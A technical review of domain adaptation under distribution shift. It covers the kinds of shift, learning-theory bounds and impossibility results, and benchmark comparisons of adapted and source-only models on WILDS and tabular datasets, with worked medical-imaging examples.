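# Domain adaptation and the limits of its robustness to distribution change

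## What domain adaptation is and what can change between domains

Domain adaptation is the branch of machine learning that takes a model trained on one body of data and makes it work on another. A supervised model learns a rule from labelled examples, such as scans that doctors have marked malignant or benign. The textbook theory assumes that later cases come from the same population as those examples, but often they don't. Scanners differ between medical centres in vendor, calibration and protocol, and words common in biomedical articles hardly occur in financial news. In an early case from the 1970s, which Kouw and Loog (2019) recount in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, economists estimated women's wages from the records of women who had jobs. The estimates did not hold for women in general, because women with and without jobs differed in age, education and number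 of children.

Formally, a domain is a joint probability distribution p(x,y), where x is the input (for example, a scan, perhaps with the patient's age), y is the label, and p(x,y) gives the frequency of each combination. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where somebody wants to use the model. The trained model before any adaptation is called the initial model. It is called the source-only model when it is used unchanged on the target, where it serves as the baseline that any adaptation has to beat.

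Terminology in this field is loose, as Lemberger and Panico (2020) complain in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*. Both they and Kouw and Loog reserve "domain adaptation" for a single task and treat transfer learning as a wider category. Kouw and Loog study unsupervised domain adaptation, where the source data is labelled and the target data is not. Lemberger and Panico class fine-tuning (further training on new labelled data) as transfer learning. A broader sense of "domain adaptation" that includes fine-tuning is more useful for questions about robustness, because any update that fits a model to a new domain can make it more or less robust.

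### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

p(x,y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) is the frequency of each input, p(y|x) is the probability of each label given the input, p(y) is the frequency of each class, and p(x|y) describes how inputs vary within a class. The standard kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes and which stays fixed. For example, developers might train a classifier at one hospital to estimate from an image whether a tumour is malignant, then move it to a new hospital.

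If the new hospital sees older patients, p(x) changes. If a given image from a patient of a given age is still as likely to show cancer, p(y|x) stays the same, and the change is called covariate shift. A model that had learned p(y|x) perfectly would still give the right probabilities there, and Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call this case "directly transportable". But real models only approximate p(y|x). They fit best where the source had the most cases, and covariate shift gives more weight to cases they fit less well. If the model receives only the image, and age raises the risk in ways the image does not show, then p(y|x) differs between the hospitals and the covariate shift assumption fails.

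Now suppose that the patients are alike in age but more of them have cancer. Malignant and benign tumours each look the same as before, so p(x|y) stays the same while p(y) changes. This is called label shift. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) gives medical screening and fraud detection as typical settings. Label shift also changes p(y|x). Suppose an appearance is three times as common among malignant tumours as among benign ones. A tumour with that appearance has a 25% chance of being malignant if one tumour in ten is malignant, and a 75% chance if half are. The odds of malignancy become nine times as high for this appearance and for every other, so a model whose probabilities were right at the old hospital would still rank patients correctly at the new one, but its probabilities would be much too low.

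Which assumption fits depends on whether the input x causes the label y or the reverse. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, recommends assuming covariate shift when x causes y and label shift when y causes x, as when diseases cause symptoms. For medical images, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. Editing the image would not change a biopsy result, so the tumour is the cause and the image is the effect, but it would change a radiologist's label of "suspicious", which is caused by the image. Two classifiers that use the same images can therefore need different assumptions.

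Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). Suppose pathologists at the new hospital follow a different diagnostic criterion and call certain borderline growths malignant that the old hospital called benign, so the same image now gets a different label. Lemberger and Panico add the condition that p(x) stays the same, which separates this case from label shift, where p(y|x) changes only because prevalence does. Under that condition, unlabelled scans from the two hospitals have the same distribution, and no method that uses only scans can detect the change. The usual remedy is new labels, though the textbook notes that when a concept drifts slowly, a few training steps on recent data may be enough. Methods advertised for "semantic" shift are of little help here. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that they typically deal with classes that appear in only one domain, and rarely with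 an old label whose meaning has changed.

Real changes of domain combine these shifts and add others. In medical imaging, Castro and colleagues describe population, prevalence and annotation shift, which correspond roughly to covariate, label and concept shift. They add manifestation shift, where the disease itself looks different in the body, and acquisition shift, where a different scanner or protocol produces a different image of the same anatomy. Combined shifts can mislead a model in ways that no single shift would. In their example, a team trains a prostate cancer model on high-resolution research scans, mostly of younger men, then uses it on ordinary clinical scans of men in a different age range. The model may have learned that image quality predicts cancer.

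All of this assumes that the source data are informative about the target. Support overlap is the condition that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. If the old hospital never saw a patient over 80, its data contain no evidence about such patients, however many younger ones it recorded. The textbook describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. The company had samples from sick patients but few from healthy men of that age, so it used blood from university students as the healthy comparison. The two groups were easy to tell apart, but this didn't help detect the disease, because they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and much else. According to the textbook, conventional methods were unlikely to fix the problem.

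### Natural and artificial change

Natural change is change that nobody designed, such as a new site, another year or a different population. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) cites evolving clinical conditions as an example. Artificial change is deliberate. Its mildest form is simulated corruption, in which researchers test a model on images they have rotated, added noise to or reduced in contrast. Attackers can also craft adversarial inputs to make one particular model err, or poison the data a model learns from, which may include the data used to adapt it. NIST, the US standards institute, calls these two attacks evasion and poisoning in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

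It is not always clear whether a change is artificial. Spammers who rewrite their messages to get past a filter are making an artificial change. But loan applicants who start wearing Oxford shoes because a lender's model favours people who wear them (another of the textbook's examples) may not mean to attack the model.

Researchers often test models on simulated corruption, such as added noise, because it is easy to produce, but the results are weak evidence of how a model will handle natural change, such as a move to a new hospital. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared models by their effective robustness, meaning accuracy on shifted data beyond what their ordinary accuracy would predict. Across eight comparisons of synthetic with natural dataset shifts, the correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.61, and the two highest both involved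 datasets drawn from video. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reported a slightly more encouraging result, that some selections of corruptions predicted natural robustness much better than others.

### The families of method

Reweighting keeps the source data but changes how much each example counts in training. Kouw and Loog give the example of a heart disease classifier trained on patients in Budapest and meant for Long Beach, California, where patients are older. The Budapest patients who most resemble those in Long Beach get more weight. The method assumes covariate shift, or label shift if the weights are applied to classes. When the domains differ greatly, a few patients can get nearly all the weight.

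Aligning representations means changing the inputs, or the features the model computes from them, until the two domains look alike. In the same example, this could mean shifting the Hungarian ages upwards before training. Kouw and Loog warn that matching the inputs does not guarantee a match in p(y|x). Castro and colleagues add that domain adaptation can do harm when prevalence differs between domains. In that case, alignment forces some malignant target images to match benign source images.

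In self-training, the model predicts labels for the target inputs, then trains again using those predictions, usually the confident ones, as pseudo-labels. This helps as long as most of the pseudo-labels are right. Otherwise, it reinforces the model's errors.

Test-time adaptation updates the model while it is in use, adjusting it to each batch of unlabelled inputs as it arrives. *DOME* (2026) sorts the methods into three groups: some push the model towards more confident predictions, some pull its features towards stored class prototypes, and some train it to give the same answer for altered copies of an input. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) points out that early mistakes can compound because each update builds on the one before.

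Supervised fine-tuning continues training the initial model on labelled target cases. The labels are expensive, but they make fine-tuning the only one of the five methods that can learn a changed diagnostic criterion.

Domain generalisation is a related field with a harder task, because its developers have no data from the target domain. They train a model on several source domains, hoping that whatever works on all of them will also work on a new one, and do not adapt it afterwards.

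| Method | Source data | Target data | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | labelled | unlabelled | before use |
| Alignment of representations | labelled | unlabelled | before use |
| Self-training | usually labelled | unlabelled | before use |
| Test-time adaptation | none beyond the initial model | unlabelled, as it arrives | during use |
| Supervised fine-tuning | none beyond the initial model | labelled | before use |
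| Domain generalisation | labelled, several domains | none | not after training |

### Accuracy, discrimination and calibration

Whether a model still works in a new domain depends on how its performance is measured. Accuracy is the share of cases it classifies correctly, given some threshold for calling a case positive. Discrimination is its ability to rank cases, usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen malignant case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the patients it gives a 20% risk have cancer.

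A model can have a high AUC but poor calibration and accuracy, as an example with ten patients shows. Two have malignant tumours, and the model gives them probabilities of malignancy of 0.95 and 0.85. The eight with benign tumours get 0.90, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.75, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.70. The malignant case scores higher in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of a malignant and a benign case, so the AUC is about 0.94. Yet the average probability is 0.80, although only 20% of the patients have cancer. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the model classifies all ten tumours as malignant and is correct for two. Raising the threshold to 0.82 makes nine classifications correct without changing any score. A model that gives every patient 0.20 is perfectly calibrated on this group and reaches 80% accuracy at the 0.5 threshold by classifying every tumour as benign, but it can't distinguish malignant tumours from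 benign ones.

*Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (Moffett, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a breast tumour classifier from Duke University tested on images from Emory University. Emory's patients were younger, its images came from a different mix of machines, and 27 of its 103 images showed cancer, compared with 36 of 78 at Duke. The AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.74, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so the loss of discrimination is uncertain. The increase in false alarms is clearer. At a threshold chosen on the Duke data, the model flagged 18 of 42 benign images at Duke and 65 of 76 at Emory.

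Lower prevalence cannot explain that jump, because label shift does not change how benign tumours look. The share of benign tumours above a fixed threshold should have stayed at about 43%, but it rose to 86%, so the benign images must have differed. Moffett and colleagues find signs of all five of Castro's shifts, including different scanners, different image processing and looser outlines around the tumours, but they cannot separate the causes with their data.

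### The safety concern and the questions it raises

A hospital that checked only the AUC might have missed most of this. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists such unnoticed failure among five research problems concerning practical sources of accidents in machine learning. When the data change, it says, systems may perform poorly and also "wrongly assume that their performance is good". Its examples include speech recognisers that are highly confident in wrong transcriptions of noisy speech, and a medical classifier so confident in a wrong diagnosis that nobody flags the case for human inspection.

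"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sets two goals for a model used on a different distribution from the one it was trained on. The model should often perform well on the new distribution, and it should detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. Calibration serves the second goal, and a model can be well calibrated even where it is inaccurate. For speech recognition, the paper proposes aiming for well-calibrated results on noisy and accented speech even where the results are not good. It describes the standard assumption of covariate shift as very strong and untestable, because testing it would require the missing target labels, and warns that a method relying on it can fail silently.

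Domain adaptation mainly aims to make a model perform well on one particular target domain. A model adapted to a new hospital may do better there but worse at the next one, or at the same one a year later. Whether adaptation makes a model less susceptible to change, natural or artificial, therefore depends on the answers to three questions. What must developers assume about the source and target domains to trust that adaptation will help? How can they adapt a model without losing the robustness it already had? Once a monitoring system detects a change, how much can it correct without new labels or a human decision?

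## Proofs of what must be assumed about the domains

Learning theorists have used proofs to work out part of what developers must assume before they can trust adaptation. Some theorems put an upper limit on a model's error in the target domain. Others describe pairs of domains that satisfy a plausible assumption, such as covariate shift, but on which adaptation still fails. Most of these results concern unsupervised domain adaptation with two classes, where "error" means the share of cases that a model classifies wrongly.

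### The Ben-David bound

Much of the later work builds on a theorem that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2007 and extended in 2010. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, present it with a correction for sample size. Without the correction it reads:

target error ≤ source error + ½ d(HΔH) + λ

H is the set of classifiers the developers choose from, such as all linear rules or all networks of a given shape. The inequality holds for every classifier in H. Developers can measure a classifier's source error on labelled source cases kept out of training.

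The HΔH-divergence, d(HΔH), uses the classifiers in H to measure how different the inputs of the two domains are. Any two of these classifiers may disagree more often on one domain's inputs than on the other's, and the divergence is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair. If two classifiers disagree on 2% of the old hospital's scans and on 30% of the new one's, the divergence is at least 0.56. In practice, developers estimate it without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better that classifier succeeds, the larger the divergence. The result depends on H. Redko and colleagues show two intermingled samples that a linear classifier could not separate but a non-linear one separated fairly well, so the same two domains were close for linear classifiers and far apart for non-linear ones.

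The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single classifier in H can reach. If some classifier in H has 1% error at the old hospital and 3% at the new one, λ is at most 0.04. For a classifier with a source error of 5%, if half the divergence is 0.10, the theorem then guarantees a target error of at most 19%.

To prove the theorem, let h be the developers' classifier and h* the one that achieves λ. Whenever h errs on a target case, either h* errs too or the two disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most half the divergence. Whenever they disagree on a source case, one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these bounds gives the theorem.

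Nobody can compute λ without target labels, because one of its two terms is an error rate on the target. Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017) point out in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* that estimating λ takes labelled data from both domains. Unlabelled scans from the new hospital are equally compatible with a λ near 0 and a λ near 1. Developers who adapt a model without target labels must therefore assume that one rule works in both domains.

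Ben-David and colleagues also analysed training on a weighted mixture of labelled source and target cases. Let A be the sum of half the divergence, its sampling correction and λ, and let V be the VC dimension of H, a standard measure of how rich a class of classifiers is. Once there are about V/A² labelled target cases, the best mixture by their analysis contains no source data, which here means none of the old hospital's data. For V = 100 and A = 0.2, that is 2,500 target cases.

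### Why covariate shift is not enough

Covariate shift does not appear in the inequality. In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues proved that it cannot replace any of the other conditions, even though it means that p(y|x) is the same in both domains and there is only one relation to learn.

Their example uses numbers between 0 and 1 as inputs. H contains the threshold rules, each of which labels every number below some cut-off 1 and the rest 0. Twelve points, spaced 2/23 apart from 0 to 22/23, alternate between the target and the source. The target consists of 0, 4/23, 8/23, ..., 20/23, all with label 1. The source consists of 2/23, 6/23, 10/23, ..., 22/23, all with label 0.

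Covariate shift holds because no number occurs in both domains, so none has two different labels. The divergence is small because two threshold rules disagree only on the numbers between their cut-offs. Since source and target points alternate, that interval contains at most one more point from one domain than from the other, and the rates of disagreement in the two domains differ by at most 1/6. Yet a classifier with no source error must put its cut-off at or below 2/23. It then gives label 0 to at least five of the six target points, all of which should get label 1.

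No other cut-off does well in both domains, and λ is 5/6. The theorem's limit on target error is therefore 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which every classifier satisfies. With finer spacing and 1,000 points in each domain, half the divergence falls to 0.001 and λ rises to 0.999.

A better algorithm would not help. A second target could have the same six inputs, all with label 0, and any adaptation method would receive the same labelled source points and unlabelled target points for both targets. Every prediction that is right for one target is wrong for the other, so the method's two error rates sum to 1 and at least one of them is 0.5 or more. By the general theorem, for any adaptation method and any amount of source labels and unlabelled target data, there is a labelling for which covariate shift holds and the divergence is as small as one likes, but the method has at least a 50% chance of doing no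 better than a coin toss.

A companion theorem proves the same failure when λ is small but the divergence is large. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example, which can be restated in terms of the two hospitals. Each image has scores for brightness and irregularity of outline, both between −1 and 1, and a tumour is malignant if its outline score is above zero. At the old hospital, all the irregular tumours happen to appear in dark images and all the smooth ones in bright images. At the new hospital it is the other way round.

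The rules "irregular means malignant" and "dark means malignant" are both perfect at the old hospital. At the new hospital, the outline rule is always right and the darkness rule is always wrong. λ is zero because the outline rule works at both hospitals, but half the divergence is 1, its maximum. The developers cannot tell which rule to keep, because they have only labelled scans from the old hospital and unlabelled scans from the new one.

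Unlabelled target data can settle some questions, however. Ben-David and colleagues gave an example in 2012 with three inputs on a line. The outer two are positive, the middle one is negative, and the available rules can cut the line only once, so no rule gets all three right. The source contains all three inputs, while the target contains the middle one and just one of the outer ones. A method without target data has to guess which outer input the target contains, and it misclassifies half of the target cases if it guesses wrong. A few unlabelled target inputs are enough to choose the right cut. Every target input in this example also occurs in the source, whereas both hopeless examples lack support overlap.

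### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is the standard form of reweighting under covariate shift. Each source case receives the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

and the developers minimise the weighted error. Suppose 90% of the old hospital's patients are under 65 and 10% are older, while the new hospital has equal numbers of each. Younger patients get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and older ones a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. If a model errs on 5% of younger and 20% of older patients, its ordinary error at the old hospital is 6.5%. Its weighted error is 12.5%, which is exactly its error at the new hospital if p(y|x) is the same there and age is the only thing that differs.

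This estimate is consistent, meaning it converges to the true target error as the source sample grows, provided that covariate shift holds and the source has enough support. For support, Johansson and colleagues require the source density to be at least some positive number ε wherever target cases occur. Without support overlap, some target cases have no source counterpart to weight, so the error on them stays unknown.

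When ε is positive but tiny, the method is still correct given unlimited data but unreliable on any real sample. If only 10 of the old hospital's 10,000 patients were over 65, each would need a weight of 500 for the ten together to represent half of the new hospital's patients. Misclassifying one of them would raise the estimated error by five percentage points. Johansson and colleagues add that high-dimensional data, such as images, often lack overlap altogether.

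Developers must also find out what the weights are, which can take an enormous amount of data. Ben-David and Ruth Urner proved this in 2012 for a problem that looks very easy. All target cases have the same label, so the only question is whether it is 0 or 1, and one labelled target case would answer it. Covariate shift holds, the divergence is zero, and every input is at least half as common in the source as in the target. Even so, a method without target labels needs at least

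√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) × N)

examples in total, where N is the number of possible inputs, ε the error it may make and δ the probability with which it may fail. The source contains other cases with the opposite label, and to tell which source cases resemble the target, the method has to encounter some of the same inputs in both samples. If an input consists of 100 yes-or-no answers, N is 2¹⁰⁰, and for ε = δ = 0.1 the formula gives about 870 trillion examples.

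Weighting can also make a good model worse if covariate shift does not hold. In another of the 2010 examples, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The threshold rule with the lowest source error has its cut-off at 0.7 and errs only on inputs above 0.9. If the target labels match the source labels, this rule gets every target case wrong, and weighting corrects all of them by moving the cut-off to 1. But if the target labels are all 0, the unweighted rule is already correct on the target, and the same weighting makes it wrong on every case.

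Suppose instead that the target cases have label 0 because the labelling criterion has changed. The source-only model is now right every time, and weighting makes it much less accurate. The unlabelled data are the same in both situations. λ is smaller when weighting fails (0.1 against 0.2), so even a developer who knew that a good joint rule existed could not rely on weighting to find it.

### Aligned representations

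Alignment methods try to avoid needing overlap in the raw inputs. A network turns each input x into a representation z, and a classifier predicts the label from z. Developers train both parts to minimise the source error plus a penalty for any difference between the distributions of z in the two domains. Researchers have often justified this with the Ben-David bound, because training reduces two of its three terms.

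Johansson and colleagues object that the third term, λ, may rise. The classifier must give the same label to any two inputs with the same z, so fewer rules are available and the lowest joint error cannot fall. In the example with brightness and outline, each score taken alone has the same distribution at both hospitals. A network that keeps only brightness and one that keeps only the outline can therefore both achieve perfect alignment and zero source error, which makes the training objective zero for both. At the new hospital, the brightness network gets every case wrong and the outline network gets every case right. λ is 1 for classifiers that receive only brightness and 0 for those that receive only the outline.

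In the same example, covariate shift holds for the original inputs but not for the representation. Once a network has discarded the outline, darkness indicates cancer at the old hospital and no cancer at the new one. Covariate shift is guaranteed to hold for the representation only if the representation is invertible, meaning that it loses no information about the input. Johansson and colleagues conclude that successful adaptation is often "entirely reliant on making appropriate assumptions about unobservable quantities."

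Label shift forces errors on any classifier whose representations match exactly across domains. Suppose that half of the source cases are positive and 90% of the target cases are. If the representations match exactly, the classifier must call the same share q of cases positive in both domains. Its source error is at least the distance between q and 0.5, because a classifier that calls 70% of cases positive when only 50% are must be wrong about at least 20% of them. Likewise, its target error is at least the distance between q and 0.9. The two distances sum to at least 0.4 whatever q is. A model with 2% source error must therefore err on at least 38% of target cases, and better training on the source cannot lower that minimum.

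The source-only model has no such limit. If the two classes look the same as before and an error-free rule separates them, that rule still makes no errors when the class proportions change. In that case, alignment causes the failure, and the same pattern appears in benchmark comparisons.

Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version that also covers imperfect alignment:

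source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_label − d_rep)²

Here d_label is the distance between the class frequencies of the two domains, and d_rep is the distance between their representations. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap. The result applies when d_label is at least as large as d_rep. For the example with 50% and 90% and perfect alignment, it gives a lower bound on total error of only about 0.07, far weaker than the direct calculation. The result is useful because it is general. Whenever class frequencies differ, bringing the representations closer than the labels raises the minimum total error.

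Exact alignment is also stricter than it needs to be. Johansson and colleagues compared two artificial problems using the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that many alignment methods penalise. The source covered the whole target in the first problem, which made consistent estimation possible, but only part of it in the second. The distance was smaller in the second problem, so minimising it would have favoured the harder case. They propose penalising missing support instead, using a measure that was 0 for the first problem and 0.33 for the second. This penalty does not require frequencies to match, but their error bound still contains an unobservable term for the information that the representation has lost.

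### Weaker assumptions and tests that can refuse

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu et al., 2019) takes a similar approach, letting the target be up to 1 + β times as dense as the source at any point in the representation. In the label-shift example, positive cases are 1.8 times as common in the target and negative ones are rarer, so β = 0.8 allows a classifier with no errors in either domain. The relaxation does not help in the brightness example, because the two domains' distributions match exactly in the misleading representation.

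Other work uses more data so that it can assume less. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) assume that the change happens in small steps and that unlabelled data exist for each step, such as monthly scans from an ageing machine. The model labels each month's data and retrains on those labels before moving on to the next month. They prove that this can limit the error in cases where adapting directly from the first month to the last would fail. The proof requires each step to be small compared with the gap between the classes, and the bound on the error grows exponentially with the number of steps.

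Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023), allow the learner to decline to return a classifier. It runs a test on labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and if the test accepts, it returns a classifier with a guaranteed low target error. To rule out a learner that always declines, they require the test to accept whenever the source and target inputs have the same distribution. They give efficient algorithms for several standard classes, including half-spaces, which separate the two labels with a flat boundary. The algorithms assume that source inputs follow a known distribution, such as a Gaussian, but make no such assumption about the target.

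For half-spaces, the test estimates the region where classifiers that fit the source data could still disagree, then checks whether many target inputs fall in it. In the brightness example, every image from the new hospital falls in that region, so a method with this test would return no classifier. An ordinary adaptation method would return one of the two rules with no warning.

The guarantee of low error for half-spaces assumes that one half-space fits both domains. When none does, the guarantee again includes λ. In the example with alternating points, no threshold rule fits both domains, and no test of the unlabelled points could reveal this, because the same points might all have had label 0. A test on unlabelled data can replace an assumption about the inputs, but not the assumption about how labels relate to inputs.

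### Measuring both kinds of shift when supports differ

Labels from the target would allow developers to check that assumption, but it still isn't obvious what to measure. Measuring concept shift seems to require comparing p(y|x) in the two domains at the same x, but the source's p(y|x) has no definite value for inputs that never occur in the source. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the average difference in p(y|x) between the domains can then be almost anything, depending on values that the source data do not determine. This affects another result of Zhao and colleagues, an upper bound on target error that replaces λ with an explicit measure of concept shift.

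Chen and Xia solve this by comparing nearby inputs. They use optimal transport, which finds the way to rearrange one distribution into another that moves probability the shortest distance on average. That average distance is their measure of covariate shift. The rearrangement also pairs source inputs with target inputs, mostly close ones, and their measure of concept shift is the average difference between the label distributions within pairs. They add a small term that favours spreading probability over more pairs, which makes the rearrangement unique.

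The alternating points are a case of pure covariate shift by the classical definition. Under the new measure, without the additional term, each target point moves 2/23 to its neighbour in the source, so the covariate shift is about 0.09. The labels differ in every pair, so the concept shift is 1, the maximum. The new measure therefore attributes nearly all of the shift to the labels, which fits the way the classifiers fail.

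Chen and Xia also derive an upper bound. If the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and label, it reads:

target error ≤ source error + L × covariate shift + concept shift

L limits how quickly the model's output can change as its input changes. A threshold rule's output jumps at the cut-off, so it has no finite L, and the bound covers only smoother models. But the bound also applies to regression and to more than two classes, and it allows for labels that are partly random.

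They tested the bound on three tasks. One used data on 9,000 enzyme mutations from 180 families, with 60 families as the source and each of the other 120 as a separate target. Most of the bounds lay slightly above the measured errors, and concept shift accounted for the failure to generalise. The bounds also followed the errors on handwritten digits whose colours changed between domains. For object recognition across artistic styles, the bounds were much looser but still moved in the same direction as the errors.

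Estimating concept shift this way takes labelled target data, and with those labels a developer could measure the target error directly. The method is therefore more useful for finding out why a model fails than for predicting whether it will. A large covariate shift with little concept shift would suggest that weighting or alignment might help, while a large concept shift would call for new labels. The estimator also counts some label noise as concept shift, for example when doctors often disagree about similar images. Chen and Xia prove that this overestimate is limited by the error that no model could avoid.

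### Worst cases and typical data

None of these theorems gives the probability that adaptation will fail at a real hospital. The impossibility results show that a bad labelling exists for every method, and the bad labelling in the example switches labels at every step of 2/23. Diagnoses probably don't alternate like that as an image changes slightly. But ruling out such labellings is an assumption, and the resulting guarantees can be very weak.

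In 2012, Ben-David and colleagues studied a method that gives each target case the label of its nearest source case. They assumed covariate shift, limited how much rarer an input could be in the source than in the target, and required a minimum distance between cases with different labels. Under these conditions, the target error goes to zero as the source sample grows, without any target data. But the sample their formula requires can be very large. If there are ten input variables scaled from 0 to 1, cases with different labels are at least 0.5 apart, and inputs are at least half as common in the source as in the target, it takes more than 10⁴⁰ source examples to guarantee at most 10% error with at most a 10% chance of failure. The matching impossibility result rules out success only below about 190 examples, so a typical problem could need any number in between.

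The Ben-David bound can be just as uninformative in practice. Its correction for sample size depends on the VC dimension of H. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and 100,000 unlabelled images from each domain, the correction alone is about 2. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound then places no limit on the target error, although the model may still do well on the target.

Part of the looseness comes from the divergence, which depends on the two classifiers in H whose disagreement changes most between domains, even if no training procedure would produce them. Germain and colleagues replace this maximum with an average over classifiers, weighted towards those that training favours. They prove that the averaged divergence is never larger than the HΔH-divergence, and developers can estimate it from unlabelled samples. Their first bound still has a term that requires target labels. Their second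 bound has three terms: the classifiers' disagreement on target inputs, their source error multiplied by a factor that grows as the domains diverge, and a term for the part of the target that lies outside the source. Adaptation works only if the last term is small, so averaging does not remove the need for the domains to overlap.

Researchers need target labels to check whether an actual pair of domains has a small λ and enough overlap. Those who build benchmarks have these labels and can compare an adapted model directly with the source-only one.

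## Benchmark comparisons of adapted and unadapted models

A benchmark for domain adaptation is a collection of datasets, each divided into source and target domains. Its builders withhold the target labels during training and use them afterwards to score the models. For years, most image benchmarks paired photographs with sketches, cartoons or synthetic renderings of the same objects, or paired one set of digits with another. Adaptation often did well on these benchmarks, but results on distribution changes that arise in practice have been much more mixed.

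### Which assumptions hold in collected data

Credit scoring and medical diagnosis often use tabular data, meaning rows of named variables such as age or income. Researchers had paid little attention to distribution shift in such data, according to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), which assembled datasets to study it. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, used eight of these datasets, including ones on hospital readmission, diabetes, income and receipt of food stamps. They measured each kind of shift by mutual information, which is 0 if a distribution is the same in every domain and grows as the domains differ more.

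Covariate shift ranged from 0.02 for diabetes to 0.31 for ASSISTments, an education dataset. Label shift ranged from 0.02 for unemployment to 0.41 for public health coverage. Reddy and colleagues also found changes in p(x|y) and p(y|x) in all eight datasets. If they are right, neither the covariate shift assumption nor the label shift assumption holds exactly in any of the datasets.

The published values for concept shift can't be correct, however. By definition, covariate shift plus concept shift must equal label shift plus the change in p(x|y). For hospital readmission, the other three estimates imply a concept shift of 0.078, but the published value is 2.032. When calculated from the other estimates, concept shift ranges from 0.02 to 0.42 across the eight datasets and exceeds covariate shift in three of them (diabetes, hypertension and public coverage). These figures are rough because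 they are differences between estimates, but they suggest that concept shift is common and sometimes the larger problem.

Reddy and colleagues blame hidden variables that influence both the inputs and the label. In the food stamps data, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. When policy differs between states, all the factors of p(x,y) can change at once. In a simulation of this kind, the outcome rose with the input within every domain, but a linear model trained on the pooled data predicted that it would fall. Adding summary statistics of each domain's inputs corrected the direction, and adding a variable related to the hidden one improved the predictions further.

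Using more variables also helped on the real data. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, averaged 69.9% accuracy in new domains when it used only variables that clearly cause the outcome, and 77.0% when it used all available variables. WhyShift, a 2023 study of tabular data by Jiashuo Liu and colleagues, led to similar advice. According to Reddy and colleagues, it found that collecting variables that make p(y|x) more stable across domains improved accuracy in new ones. Reweighting and alignment can't add such variables to a dataset that lacks them.

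Three training methods designed for robustness across domains did worse than XGBoost, averaging 72.3%, 64.9% and 63.1%. An ordinary neural network reached 73.3%. The three methods use domain generalisation and robust training, so none of them adapted to target data. The averages come from five random choices of settings, which may be unfair to methods that need careful tuning.

### Natural shifts with unlabelled data

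Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) ran the broadest test of unsupervised adaptation on natural change in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten datasets in WILDS, a benchmark of shifts between hospitals, countries, cameras and users. For six of the eight, they adapted models with unlabelled data from the target domains. For iWildCam and CivilComments, which had no such data, they used unlabelled data from other domains of the same type.

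The comparison included two alignment methods. DANN trains a network so that a second classifier cannot distinguish source features from target features, while CORAL matches the means and covariances of the two sets of features. It also included three forms of self-training. Pseudo-Label updates its labels with every batch. FixMatch does too, but it takes the label from a lightly altered image and trains the model to predict it from a heavily altered one. Noisy Student trains a teacher model fully before using its labels to train a student. The remaining methods, SwAV for images and masked language modelling for text, learn features from unlabelled data before training on source labels.

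The table gives results on the target domains. Higher scores are better throughout. F1 combines the share of a model's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds.

| Dataset and task | What changes | Measure | Source-only | Best adapted | Worst adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours | hospital | accuracy | 82.0 | 91.4 (SwAV) | 67.7 (Pseudo-Label) |
| FMoW, land use | year and region | accuracy, worst region | 34.8 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) | 32.1 (FixMatch) |
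| iWildCam, animal species | camera | F1, averaged over species | 32.2 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) | 27.9 (CORAL) |
| PovertyMap, wealth | country | correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.49 | 0.45 (SwAV) | 0.30 (FixMatch) |
| GlobalWheat, wheat heads | place and time | accuracy, averaged over domains | 50.5 | 49.3 (Noisy Student) | 42.7 (Pseudo-Label) |
| OGB-MolPCBA, molecules | molecular scaffold | average precision | 28.3 | 27.5 (Noisy Student) | 19.7 (Pseudo-Label) |
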